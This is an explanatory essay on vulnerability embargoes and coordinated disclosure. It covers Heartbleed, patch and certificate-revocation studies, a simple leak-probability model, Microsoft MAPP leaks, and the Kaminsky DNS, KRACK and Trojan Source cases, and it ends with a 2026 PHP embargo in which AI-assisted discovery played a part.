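CloudFlare, Akamai and Facebook knew about Heartbleed before the public did. Others did not, including Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Juniper, Pinterest, GoDaddy, Ubuntu and Australia's national response team. According to Durumeric and colleagues, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's own browser, did not know either. CERT/CC's records show that it notified at least one affected vendor, Blue Coat, on 8 April, a day after the bug became public.

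Several critics objected to the order in which Google told people. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told the Illawarra Mercury that Google should have gone to OpenSSL first, not to "their friends". Lani Refiti of the Australian Information Security Association also blamed OpenSSL for withholding such a serious flaw for six days. A security worker at a large Linux distribution, who spoke anonymously, said vendors should get at least three days' notice of a flaw in such widespread code, and ideally seven. John Edgar of the cloud company DigitalOcean, which had to patch its servers in a rush, told eWeek the process was "absolutely atrocious". He accused Codenomicon of seeking publicity by giving the flaw a name, a logo and a website. Codenomicon replied that it had written the material to help vendors, and had posted it only because others published sooner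 than expected.

Others thought the process had gone well. Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, said it was as good as any disclosure he had seen. The flaw was two years old, so he doubted that 11 more days made much difference, and he expected any larger group of insiders to leak the secret. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, suggested that Google may have needed the time because it had perhaps a million servers to patch. Casey Ellis, who runs a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, thought Google would have been irresponsible not to protect its own users, but that it had let the secret spread beyond those who needed to know.

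Hunt's point justifies some delay before Google told OpenSSL, but it does not explain why Google told other service providers first, or why the distributions heard nothing between 1 April and the night of 6 April. Perez asked why coordination could not have started when OpenSSL first learned of the flaw. If it had, the distributions would have had about six days' notice even with the early publication, which is close to what the anonymous critic wanted.

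CloudFlare also made public use of its early notice. On 7 April, Sullivan announced in *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* that the company had fixed the flaw the week before, and he praised the process as responsible disclosure. *Message from CloudFare concerning Heartbleed (updated)* (Dissent, 2014) records that the company then emailed its customers to say they had been safe for a week before the announcement.

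Early notice let CloudFlare and Akamai protect their customers from new attacks before the public knew about Heartbleed, but both companies had to do the rest of the repair afterwards. CloudFlare later said that it had simply removed the heartbeat function, without knowing the full extent of the flaw or even its name. After the flaw was made public, it investigated whether attackers could have taken private keys in the previous two years, and then replaced every certificate it managed. Akamai believed that its own way of storing keys had protected them, but SecurityWeek reported that a researcher then found a mistake in it. Akamai had to replace its customers' certificates as well.

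### How quickly websites patched

Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet to track how many servers had been patched. They sent each server a heartbeat request with no content and a stated length of zero. A patched server ignores such a request, but a vulnerable one replies with a little random padding, so the researchers could identify it without reading its memory. From 9 April, two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, they repeatedly tested the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. An error in their scanner made it count a server as safe if the test timed out. They estimated that the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts, so somewhat more servers were vulnerable than they reported.

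Researchers could not measure how many sites were vulnerable on 7 April, but they could estimate a range. Among popular sites with encryption, at most about 55% were vulnerable, based on the share that had both the heartbeat function and an affected type of server software. At least 24% were vulnerable, based on the share that used affected server software and supported other features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL.

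| Date | Popular encrypted sites still vulnerable | All encrypted web servers still vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April (publication) | 24–55% | not measured |
| 9 April | 11.5% | about 6% |
| 4 June | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Owners of popular sites had fixed between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable ones within two days. By 4 June, 58 days after publication, patch coverage was between 87% and 94%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first two weeks.

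The largest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable. When another researcher, Al-Bassam, tested them 22 hours after publication, five still were, including Yahoo, and within 48 hours none were. Elsewhere, patching depended heavily on a few companies. On 9 April, ten networks, mostly belonging to web hosts and cloud providers, contained over half of all vulnerable servers but less than a tenth of all encrypted servers. When several of these hosts finally patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

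A full scan on 24 April found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. Of these, 56% were embedded devices, many of which their administrators probably had no way to patch at the time. The researchers identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants.

Durumeric and colleagues thought that poor coordination had delayed patching, because several makers of operating systems had no updates ready on the day Heartbleed was disclosed. That plausibly explains the delay in the first days, but not the later plateau in patching, because by late April updates had been available for weeks.

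### Most owners did not replace their certificates

Site owners did much worse at replacing and revoking certificates than at patching. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched a month later but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key and so gained nothing, and only 19% revoked the old certificate.

These were the slower sites, since the most diligent owners had finished before the first scan. Zhang and colleagues tried to include the faster ones. They used weekly certificate scans from October 2013 to the end of April 2014, and inferred from each server's remaining features whether it had ever run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. They tested the method on 8,651 servers that the other team had observed while they were vulnerable, and it identified 98% of them.

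Three weeks after Heartbleed was made public, site owners had replaced only 27% of the 107,712 exposed certificates and revoked less than 13%. They had not revoked 60% of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed. A fifth of those unrevoked certificates would stay valid for two years or more, and some until 2020, so a thief who had copied a key in 2014 could have used it long after the site installed the patch.

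Human behavior seems to have caused the delay. Revocations fell every weekend, although 95% of the authorities had updated their lists of revoked certificates within the previous day. Zhang and colleagues informally questioned seven administrators, some of whom said their servers held nothing sensitive. Others thought they had patched quickly enough to be safe, overlooking the two years in which an attacker could have taken the key before anyone announced the flaw.

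Revoking certificates also increased internet traffic, because browsers download the lists of revoked certificates. CloudFlare's mass replacement increased one authority's list from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and CloudFlare estimated the cost of the extra traffic at about $400,000 a month.

### Whether anyone attacked first

OpenSSL kept no log, so the best evidence on earlier attacks comes from organisations that happened to have recorded their network traffic. Durumeric and colleagues searched recordings from three research networks in the United States and from a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers. They found no attempt to use the flaw up to 7 April. The longest set of recordings covered early 2012, early 2013 and the months from January 2014, while the honeypot's began in November 2013. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers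 in those periods, but the recordings would probably have missed a careful attacker with a few chosen targets.

Two reports claimed that the flaw had been used earlier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published information suggesting an attack in November 2013. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least two years. The government denied that the agency had been aware of it before it became public, in a statement that Schneier on Security quoted in *More on Heartbleed*.

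The first attempt in the recordings to exploit Heartbleed came within 21 and a half hours of publication, from a machine at the University of Latvia. By the end of April the researchers counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two-thirds came from a single service that let people test whether a site was vulnerable, so the number of real attackers was much smaller. Seven sources succeeded against 12 real servers. Most of the biggest websites had patched by the time this scanning began, but smaller ones were exposed for weeks.

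### An experiment in telling the owners

Three weeks after publication, Durumeric and colleagues tried emailing the people responsible for machines that were still vulnerable. They excluded embedded devices and looked up a contact for each remaining network address. They randomly split the contacts into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a guide to fixing them.

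After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second group, which had not yet received the email, a relative increase of 47%. A contact counted as having begun if at least one of its listed machines was fixed, so the number of safe machines may not have risen by 47%. The second group caught up after it received the emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

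The email made a difference even though the flaw had been in the news around the world. Seventeen of the contacts answered a short survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed and taken some action before the email came. Their most common explanations for the machines that were still vulnerable were that their own scans had missed them, or that they did not directly control them. The email listed particular machines, which the publicity could not do. More than three-quarters of contacts never replied, but 59% of these had done some patching within three weeks.

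### OpenSSL's rules for advance notice

Soon after Heartbleed, on 1 May 2014, OpenSSL received a report of another serious flaw. It published on 5 June, after a 35-day embargo. This time it alerted the distributions three days before publication and gave the details to each one that asked. Red Hat found a fault in the patch on the day of the alert, and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, found another a few hours later. OpenSSL sent out corrected versions before the public saw either mistake. Solar Designer (2014), in *OpenSSL seven security fixes*, thought the length of notice "just right" but worried about how long the whole process had taken. OpenSSL had still gone to service providers before the distributions, testing the fix with two major infrastructure companies on 21 May.

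In September OpenSSL published its policy on security flaws for the first time. Rich Salz, one of its developers, told Threatpost that the policy grew out of Heartbleed, and that the team had since expanded from three or four people to about a dozen. OpenSSL would give makers of general-purpose operating systems a few days' notice of serious flaws, with the patches, so that they could prepare updates and report problems. It aimed to keep such flaws secret for no more than a month. Organisations could not buy early access, IT World Canada reported, and could lose it if they leaked. The policy also barred recipients from using advance notice in their marketing. According to The Register's *OpenSSL promises devs advance notice of future bugs, slaps if they blab* (2014), OpenSSL's example of an unacceptable boast was that a service's customers "would have been protected a week ago". CloudFlare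 had told its own customers something similar in April.

OpenSSL later relaxed the rule about payment. In *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020), it announced that it might also notify its premium support customers, on the same terms as everyone else it notified. It said that these customers could help test fixes and that it already had paid staff working with them. It wanted to keep the group small partly to prevent leaks and partly to limit the work of notifying people, since each recipient needed individual attention and the patch often changed several times before release, sometimes at the last minute. The notice period was then seven days or less.

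Distributions now usually get two weeks' notice, according to OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, for flaws of moderate severity as well as serious ones. They had less than 12 hours with Heartbleed. Most websites and equipment makers still don't get this notice, because OpenSSL considers that the quickest way to protect a site is through the vendor that supplies its software. They get a public announcement, usually a week ahead, that gives only the time of the release and the severity of the flaws, so that they can have staff ready to install the release.

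## Who is told early, and how does the secret get out?

Intel had told no government about Spectre when the news broke, and OpenSSL gave the Linux distributions less than 12 hours' notice of Heartbleed. Insiders in both cases defended telling only a few organisations early as a way to prevent leaks. Telling more organisations lets more of them prepare a fix or a defence, but it also raises the risk of a leak.

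### An illustration of the trade-off

Suppose n organisations know about a flaw, and each has the same probability q of leaking it before the agreed date, whatever the others do. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − q, so the probability that all of them keep it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses an invented q of 1%.

| Organisations told | Chance that the secret survives |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.4% |
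| 50 | 60.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 200 | 13.4% |

If 50 organisations are told a secret and each keeps secrets 99% of the time, about two secrets in five will leak. With 200 organisations, a 90% chance of keeping a secret would require each to leak only about one in 1,900.

The same model gives a rough test for admitting one more organisation. Suppose the present insiders will protect V users if the secret holds and nobody if it leaks. A newcomer would protect v more users, but would multiply the chance that the secret holds by 1 − q. Admitting it is worthwhile if (1 − q)(V + v) is greater than V, that is, if v is more than q/(1 − q) times V. At a q of 1%, the newcomer has to add just over 1%, or about 810,000 servers if the insiders already protect 80 million. A large Linux distribution would pass easily, but a small one would fail even though its users are in as much danger.

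The test is too strict in two ways. First, a leak seldom destroys all the benefit of an embargo. The Spectre leak, for example, shortened a seven-month embargo by six days. Second, a newcomer may help the other insiders as well as its own users, as Red Hat and Canonical did when they tested OpenSSL's patch in June 2014.

The assumption that organisations leak independently is also doubtful, because some secrets are harder to keep than others. If half of all flaws never leaked and each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking each of the others, the average chance would still be 1%, but 200 organisations would keep 51% of their secrets instead of 13%. Other kinds of dependence make leaks more likely. Once one insider has leaked, the rest have less reason to stay quiet, and the organisations that join last may have the least at stake. The formula also leaves out everyone who finds the flaw without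 an insider's help. It shows how quickly small risks add up, but nobody has measured q well enough to predict leaks with the formula.

### How organisations get onto a list

The obvious people to tell are the vendors whose products contain the flaw, but there can be many of them. For example, the developers of PHP, the language in which many websites are written, publish source code, but hardly anyone installs PHP directly from them. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that a fix has to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the official images on Docker Hub, a library of ready-made software packages, and then through everything that other people have built on those images. Cloud hosts also need notice, as do companies such as Cloudflare that run web application firewalls, which can filter out attacks before they reach unpatched sites.

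The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has published guidelines for disclosing flaws that affect many vendors. It advises vendors to set up contacts before they need them, and to know whose components they use and who uses theirs. It also recommends bringing in a coordinator when the finder cannot reach everyone, and having a plan ready in case the flaw becomes public too soon. FIRST leaves those involved to decide how many parties to tell in advance.

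The security project Openwall runs linux-distros, a private mailing list where people who find vulnerabilities can warn many Linux distributions at once. Under the criteria in Openwall (2017), a member must actively maintain an operating system built largely from open-source parts, have users outside its own organisation, and have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days. These criteria keep out companies that only want to protect themselves and those too slow to make use of the notice.

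Openwall limits the damage from a leak by keeping embargoes short. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days. Openwall prefers fewer than seven and considers one day a reasonable minimum. It also asks finders to consider telling the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributions learn of the flaw. For Linux kernel flaws, the finder must tell the kernel's security team first and wait for the fix. The details must go to a public list as soon as the embargo ends, according to a summary of the rules on the oss-sec mailing list.

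These rules let many organisations share a secret for a short time after a few have kept it for longer. According to a proposed text for the kernel's documentation, archived on Patchew, however, the kernel team counts its occasional embargoes from the day a fix exists, whereas linux-distros counts from the first message to the list, even if there is no fix yet. A finder who writes to both groups on the same day may therefore have promised to publish before anyone has written the patch.

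### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Since 2008 Microsoft has also given advance notice to companies that cannot fix its software but make antivirus programs, firewalls and similar products. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it sends them technical details of flaws before its monthly patch release so that their products can recognise attacks on the day the patches come out, when many customers have yet to install them. This also puts details useful to attackers in the hands of dozens of companies around the world.

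In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had constructed for his report. Microsoft said the code appeared to match what it had given members of MAPP, its programme for sharing details of flaws with security companies before patches are released. In May it expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, for breaking the programme's confidentiality agreement. This is the clearest case of a leak from MAPP. Because the code surfaced after the patch, the leak gave attackers a head start only against users who had not yet installed it.

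The evidence from 2021 is weaker. The Taiwanese security company DEVCORE reported flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, early that January, and Microsoft published patches on 2 March. A group that Microsoft linked to China had been using the flaws quietly since January. At the end of February, a few days after Microsoft briefed MAPP members, attacks increased sharply. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the attackers' tools resembled demonstration code Microsoft had shared, and that Microsoft was investigating its partners. It never publicly blamed any of them. The January attacks came before the briefing, so at least one group must have learned of the flaws in another way, and that group could have passed them on.

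The same suspicion arose in July 2025 over SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation. Attacks began on 7 July, a day before the first patches. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and he thought a leak was the most likely explanation. Attackers could also have found the flaws independently, since a researcher had used them on stage at a hacking contest in May, though without publishing the details. In August, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description at the same time as the patches.

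Microsoft could do this without proving which company had leaked. It judged that members under a legal duty to pass information on were a greater risk whatever their intentions. In terms of the illustration, q differs between members, and Microsoft reduced what it gave to those whose q it thought highest. Those members' security products will recognise new attacks later than other companies' products, which leaves their customers exposed for longer.

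### Patching first and explaining later

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, tried to avoid the problem by giving everyone the fix while telling almost nobody about the flaw. He had found a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. To look up a name, an internet provider's server sent a query to another server and accepted the first reply with the right identifying number, which was one of only 65,536 possibilities. An attacker could send forged replies and try to guess the number, but experts thought this impractical because after a failed attempt the server would store the true answer, and the attacker would have to wait hours or days to try again.

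Kaminsky noticed that the attacker could ask about endless invented names within the bank's domain. Each name gave the attacker another chance to guess, and a successful forgery could include an extra entry that redirected the bank's real address. Every major maker's DNS software had the same flaw.

Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls that Kaminsky asked her to help gather the people needed to fix the DNS flaw. She worked at Microsoft at the time, and calls this the first attempt at multi-party disclosure on such a scale. When Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, Vixie went quiet and then asked him never to mention it on an unencrypted phone line again. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July 2008. The patches made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the machine, so a forger had to guess the port as well. Because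 this defends well against forged replies in general, the new code did not reveal Kaminsky's particular trick. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public and planned to explain everything at a conference about 30 days later.

The details became public after 13 days. Another researcher published a guess that was close to the truth, and Matasano, a security company that knew the details, accidentally published a blog post confirming it. Working attack code followed within two days. Kaminsky reported that 86% of the people who used the test on his website in the first few days had a vulnerable server, and that the figure had fallen to 52% by 24 July. People who test their servers on a researcher's website are not typical, so neither figure describes the internet as a whole. But if the drop is roughly right, the 13 days helped many users, though about half were still exposed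 when the attack code arrived.

### An insider that would not wait

A patch can also come out early because an insider wants to protect its own users. Mathy Vanhoef, a Belgian researcher, discovered the KRACK flaws in Wi-Fi encryption and told some vendors in July 2017. One was OpenBSD, which was later left out of the Spectre embargo. Its developers thought the KRACK embargo was too long, and it grew longer when CERT/CC joined the case and brought in many more vendors. Vanhoef agreed to a compromise in which OpenBSD could release its patch at the end of August without saying what it was for, while everyone else waited until 16 October.

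OpenBSD released its patch early with permission, and the embargo lasted another six and a half weeks. Vanhoef later called his decision to allow this a mistake, because somebody could have worked out the flaw from the patch. He said OpenBSD would in future hear of flaws nearer the end of an embargo. Telling OpenBSD later protects the other insiders, but it leaves OpenBSD's users less protected because its developers chose to protect them sooner.

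### Nineteen suppliers told at once

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge had a rare chance to compare how different organisations respond to the same secret, which they described the next year in *Talking Trojan*. They had discovered an attack, which they called Trojan Source, that hides malicious changes in source code by using the invisible characters computers need for mixing left-to-right scripts, such as English, with right-to-left ones, such as Arabic. These characters change the order in which text appears on the screen, but not the order in which a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, reads it. A reviewer may therefore see a security check in text that the compiler treats as a comment and ignores. The attack affected most programming languages, as well as many editors and the websites where developers store code.

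They wrote to 19 suppliers and set the same 99-day embargo for all of them, from 25 July to 1 November. Because the flaw and the deadline were the same, they could compare companies with non-profit projects, and suppliers that handled reports themselves with those that paid an outside platform to do it. All 19 acknowledged the report, but only nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven offered money for reports of flaws, and five of these paid, with an average payment of $2,246.

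Nobody assigned the suppliers to groups at random, and there were only 19 of them, so this was at best a natural experiment. One secret that held for 99 days is also weak evidence about how often secrets leak. The case is a better measure of how much fixing a finder gets by telling people early, and more than half of these insiders knew the secret without promising a fix. If each organisation's chance of leaking, q, is 1%, a secret survives among 19 organisations with probability 83%. Telling only the nine that promised a fix would raise that to 91%, but Boucher and Anderson could not have known beforehand which nine those would be.

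The suppliers' incentives help explain the result. Compilers, editors and code websites could each have blocked the attack, so each supplier could hope that another would do it. Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language, argued publicly for displaying the hidden characters in editors and review tools rather than changing compilers. Outside platforms add another difficulty, because companies hire them largely to filter out worthless reports, and a new kind of attack that fits none of the usual categories can look worthless.

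### The PHP leak of October 2026

The largest recent case combines most of these problems, and AI models were involved in both the discovery and the leak. PHP had two related flaws in how it managed memory and handled errors. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid. On some common servers, an attacker could use this to run any program without logging in.

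The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the memory flaw to 2024, when a developer found the first signs of it while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and every possible repair had drawbacks, such as requiring many other people to change their extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work stopped and restarted for months. A small group kept the flaw secret for about two years without fixing it. The foundation, which pays several of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

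At the end of July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. Within two weeks Calif had a working exploit, and repairing the flaw became the team's top priority.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 August | Calif reports the memory flaw, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
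| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports more ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ones |
| 16 October | Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details and helps to test the fixes |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online, and PHP brings its release forward by a day |
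| Half an hour after PHP's notice | Calif mistakenly posts a video of an exploit |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Planned time of the joint release |

Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by the end, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). In the illustration, a group of that size has a 37% chance of keeping a secret. This embargo held for ten weeks and then failed in several ways within two days.

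Most of the failures were accidents. A user of the discussion site Hacker News leaked the catalogue numbers by posting them to warn people who normally update PHP only every four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that this person apologised and said they had not known of any embargo. Other users were posting leaks too. An embargo cannot bind someone who has learned the secret second-hand and does not know it is secret. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists, among that week's security incidents, flaws in Linux that someone had posted in the wrong group chat.

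Chainguard deliberately shipped the repaired software more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons: his company had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, a good deal was already public, and other security vendors in the group had confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. He also said that anyone could download the repaired software, not just Chainguard's customers. Adermann replied that there were "no confirmed exploits", only people probing and trying. Lorenc says he warned the group at once, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

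Other evidence supports part of each account. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded one four days before the patches, when the catalogue numbers had not yet leaked. So somebody outside the group had probably heard or found something by 17 October. But the attempts may not have succeeded, and the PHP security team had identified no working exploit when it published.

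Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong. Somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. These six hours also disadvantaged distributors who were still preparing their own packages. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response for the foundation, added that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster. Lorenc's evidence better supported publishing everything at once, as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed, than letting one supplier go ahead alone.

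Earlier leaks contributed to later ones. PHP hurried its release because of the forum posts, and Lorenc cited how much was already public as one of his reasons for shipping. After the first leak, another insider was far more likely to break the embargo than in September.

### When a hint is enough

Chainguard had found the flaw on 16 October, knowing only that security news about PHP was coming. According to Lorenc, the company gave one of the most capable AI models a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP and had the result that same night. CERT/CC's warning about hints concerned people who knew which feature had the flaw, whereas Chainguard knew only which product did, and the model did most of the searching.

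Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, had a similar experience two months earlier. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes his repair of a flaw that let outsiders reach files they should not see. He found that his own AI agents could work out how to exploit the flaw when they knew only roughly what it was about. He had an advantage because he could recognise the right answer, but attackers can check their guesses by trying them.

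If a rumour is enough, then q has to cover every careless remark as well as the release of a report or an exploit. As Moussouris puts it, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." She also counts finders as a risk, because each one who reports a flaw independently becomes another party to the embargo. In the PHP case, three organisations had done so within two weeks of the first report. Kaminsky could ask a fairly small community of researchers to keep quiet, but Moussouris thinks that community is now too large for such a request.

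The number of secrets is also growing. Lorenc said that Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. If closed AI models led to 200 embargoes with 50 organisations in each, about 79 of the embargoes would fail if q were 1%. Staff handling that many secrets at once may also become less careful with each one.

Some insiders have a commercial reason to speak first. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026), the security specialist Space Rogue describes another embargo failure in November. His employer, Semgrep, had received less than a day's notice of a serious flaw and was preparing protections for its customers when another company published a blog post about the flaw roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. He blames security companies' competition for attention and warns that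 people remember who cannot be trusted.

### Who should decide

Some developers have concluded that most flaws no longer deserve an embargo. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the Go language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers used to need outside researchers' insight and silence. He thinks neither is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can both run AI models about as good as almost any researcher. The hard part is deciding which of the many possible flaws are real, which attackers must also do. Bressers (2026) reports in *Dear Open Source Developers* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now want flaws of low and medium severity reported in public, like ordinary bugs. He urges other projects to adopt similar policies because private reports are overwhelming them.

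Valsorda's argument is strongest for flaws that any available model can find. It is weaker for flaws that only the best closed models can find, because for a time few others have the defenders' knowledge. The PHP case falls in between. Chainguard needed one night and a vague hint. But nobody is known to have had a working exploit before Calif, though the flaw had been in public code since at least 2024. curl's rule avoids much of the difficulty by reserving secrecy for the most harmful flaws.

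Red Hat defended coordination a few days after the PHP release. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed in finding and exploiting flaws cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust. "Vulnpocalypse" is Red Hat's name for the flood of discoveries since April. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real effects, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. These specialists work in different organisations and have to trust one another with unfinished information. Red Hat benefits from this system, since it is among the first to hear of most flaws in Linux software. Its argument still fits the record. In the Spectre case, for example, the repair went much better after the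 companies began to talk to each other.

Trust doesn't settle who should be on the list. OpenAI proposed an answer on 21 October, the day of the PHP release, in a plan based on the previous two months. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
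2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as distributors, hosts and firewall companies, get a head start.
3. Governments hear. For PHP these included the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.
4. When the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
5. After publication, the responders issue guidance and go on helping people to install the patch.

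Whether an organisation hears early would depend on how far it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations would have to meet the same criteria. This improves on the Spectre arrangement, in which early notice depended largely on having direct dealings with a chip maker. It also includes operators and governments, although neither writes the patch. Each recipient would get only what its job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for in network records, or a working exploit.

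The plan would share few details, but OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw. A host told only to prepare for a PHP emergency knows about as much as Chainguard did on 16 October. The participants would therefore review the date if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, or if a public patch revealed it. An insider in Lorenc's position could bring his evidence to such a review, but the plan could not force him to wait for the outcome. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, but has not proposed a figure itself.

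Maintainers would make the final decision about who learns first. They know the code, and they have less reason than a cloud company or an AI developer to favour particular customers. But they may not know whom to tell. OpenAI and Wiz had to approach the large cloud hosts because the PHP team had no direct contacts there. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI led the coalition while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The PHP Foundation could also put several paid developers on the problem full time, including nights and weekends. A project with two volunteers, like the invented picture library, would have the same authority under the plan but might have nobody free to use it.

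## How much has been patched when secrecy ends?

When an embargo ends, vendors often announce that they have fixed the flaw. This can be true while nearly every user is still exposed, because the announcement may refer to any of three quantities.

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Vendor readiness | Affected vendors that have a working fix |
| Fix release | Affected products whose users can get the fix |
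| Patch coverage | Affected machines that are running the fix |

In the invented case of the picture library, only two of the three vendors had a working fix on 15 May, because nobody had told the third, the scanner manufacturer. Suppose the phone maker released its update that day, but only for newer models, which made up three-quarters of the phones in use. Vendor readiness would be 67%, release among phones 75%, and coverage among phones close to zero.

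Some vendors released fixes for Spectre and Meltdown before the flaws were made public on 3 January 2018. *Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors*, a guide by the US National Security Agency, dates Apple's macOS update to 6 December 2017 and Google's update for Chrome OS laptops to 15 December. For complete protection, Mac owners still needed a later version that Apple had not yet released.

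### Why installation comes last

Organisations test an update before installing it widely because it may break something else, as several of the Spectre and Meltdown updates did. Problems with one update can also make organisations slower to install later ones. In a 2018 survey by the security company Barkly, 72% of organisations planned to slow future rollouts because of problems with these patches. Half had no strategy for protecting machines that were waiting for a patch, which was the problem Barkly's product addressed.

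Many updates also need a restart. Microsoft (2017) listed even a March 2017 fix for displaying PDF files as requiring one. Restarting a hospital's records system means arranging a time when staff can do without it. Some fixes, such as those for Meltdown, permanently slow the machine, which gives the owner of a busy server a reason to delay them.

Other machines have no way to get the fix. Android phone owners depend on the manufacturer to adapt each update to their model, and manufacturers often stop after a few years. *Manufacturers Fail to Eliminate Vulnerabilities on Mobile Devices* (Lemos, 2015) reports a University of Cambridge study of 20,400 Android devices, which found that infrequent updates had left 88% of them vulnerable to at least one of 11 critical flaws over four years.

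Relying on someone else's code adds a further delay. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) examined 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The second application typically received its patch 11 days after the first, and in the worst case 118 days. An attacker could use that time to study the first patch and attack the second application. A computer may also hold several copies of the same faulty code. Half the machines in the study had Adobe's Flash player both in the browser and inside another Adobe program, so an owner could update one copy and wrongly believe the machine was safe.

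### Phones, office computers and clouds after Spectre

The clearest figures for phones come from Bridgeway, a British security firm that manages mobile devices for other organisations. Two weeks after Spectre and Meltdown became public, it checked more than 100,000 phones and tablets belonging to UK employers. Bridgeway's *Only 4% of Enterprise Mobile Devices Are Patched Against Meltdown & Spectre* (2018) reports that 4% were patched, at least 72% were still exposed, and another 24% could not be updated at all. Computer Weekly's *Most UK enterprise mobiles not patched for Meltdown and Spectre* attributes the 24% to the devices' age. A month later the patched share had risen to about 14%, according to CRN's *Mobile Devices Are Getting Overlooked In Spectre And Meltdown Response*.

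Bridgeway's numbers are better than most because it counted real devices instead of surveying people. But they cover only devices on its own management system, and the firm had an interest in showing that employers neglect their phones. Employers that pay for such a system probably manage their phones more carefully than most, so patch coverage elsewhere may have been even lower.

MSPoweruser's *Only 4% of Enterprise companies are fully patched against Spectre and Meltdown* reports that in a Barkly survey about office computers, 75% of organisations had begun patching but only 4% had finished. In a later survey, one month after Microsoft released its January update, a third of organisations told Barkly that no more than a quarter of their machines had it. These answers may be partly guesswork, because only 41% of the IT staff in the earlier survey knew about Microsoft's script for checking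 whether a Windows computer has all the protections.

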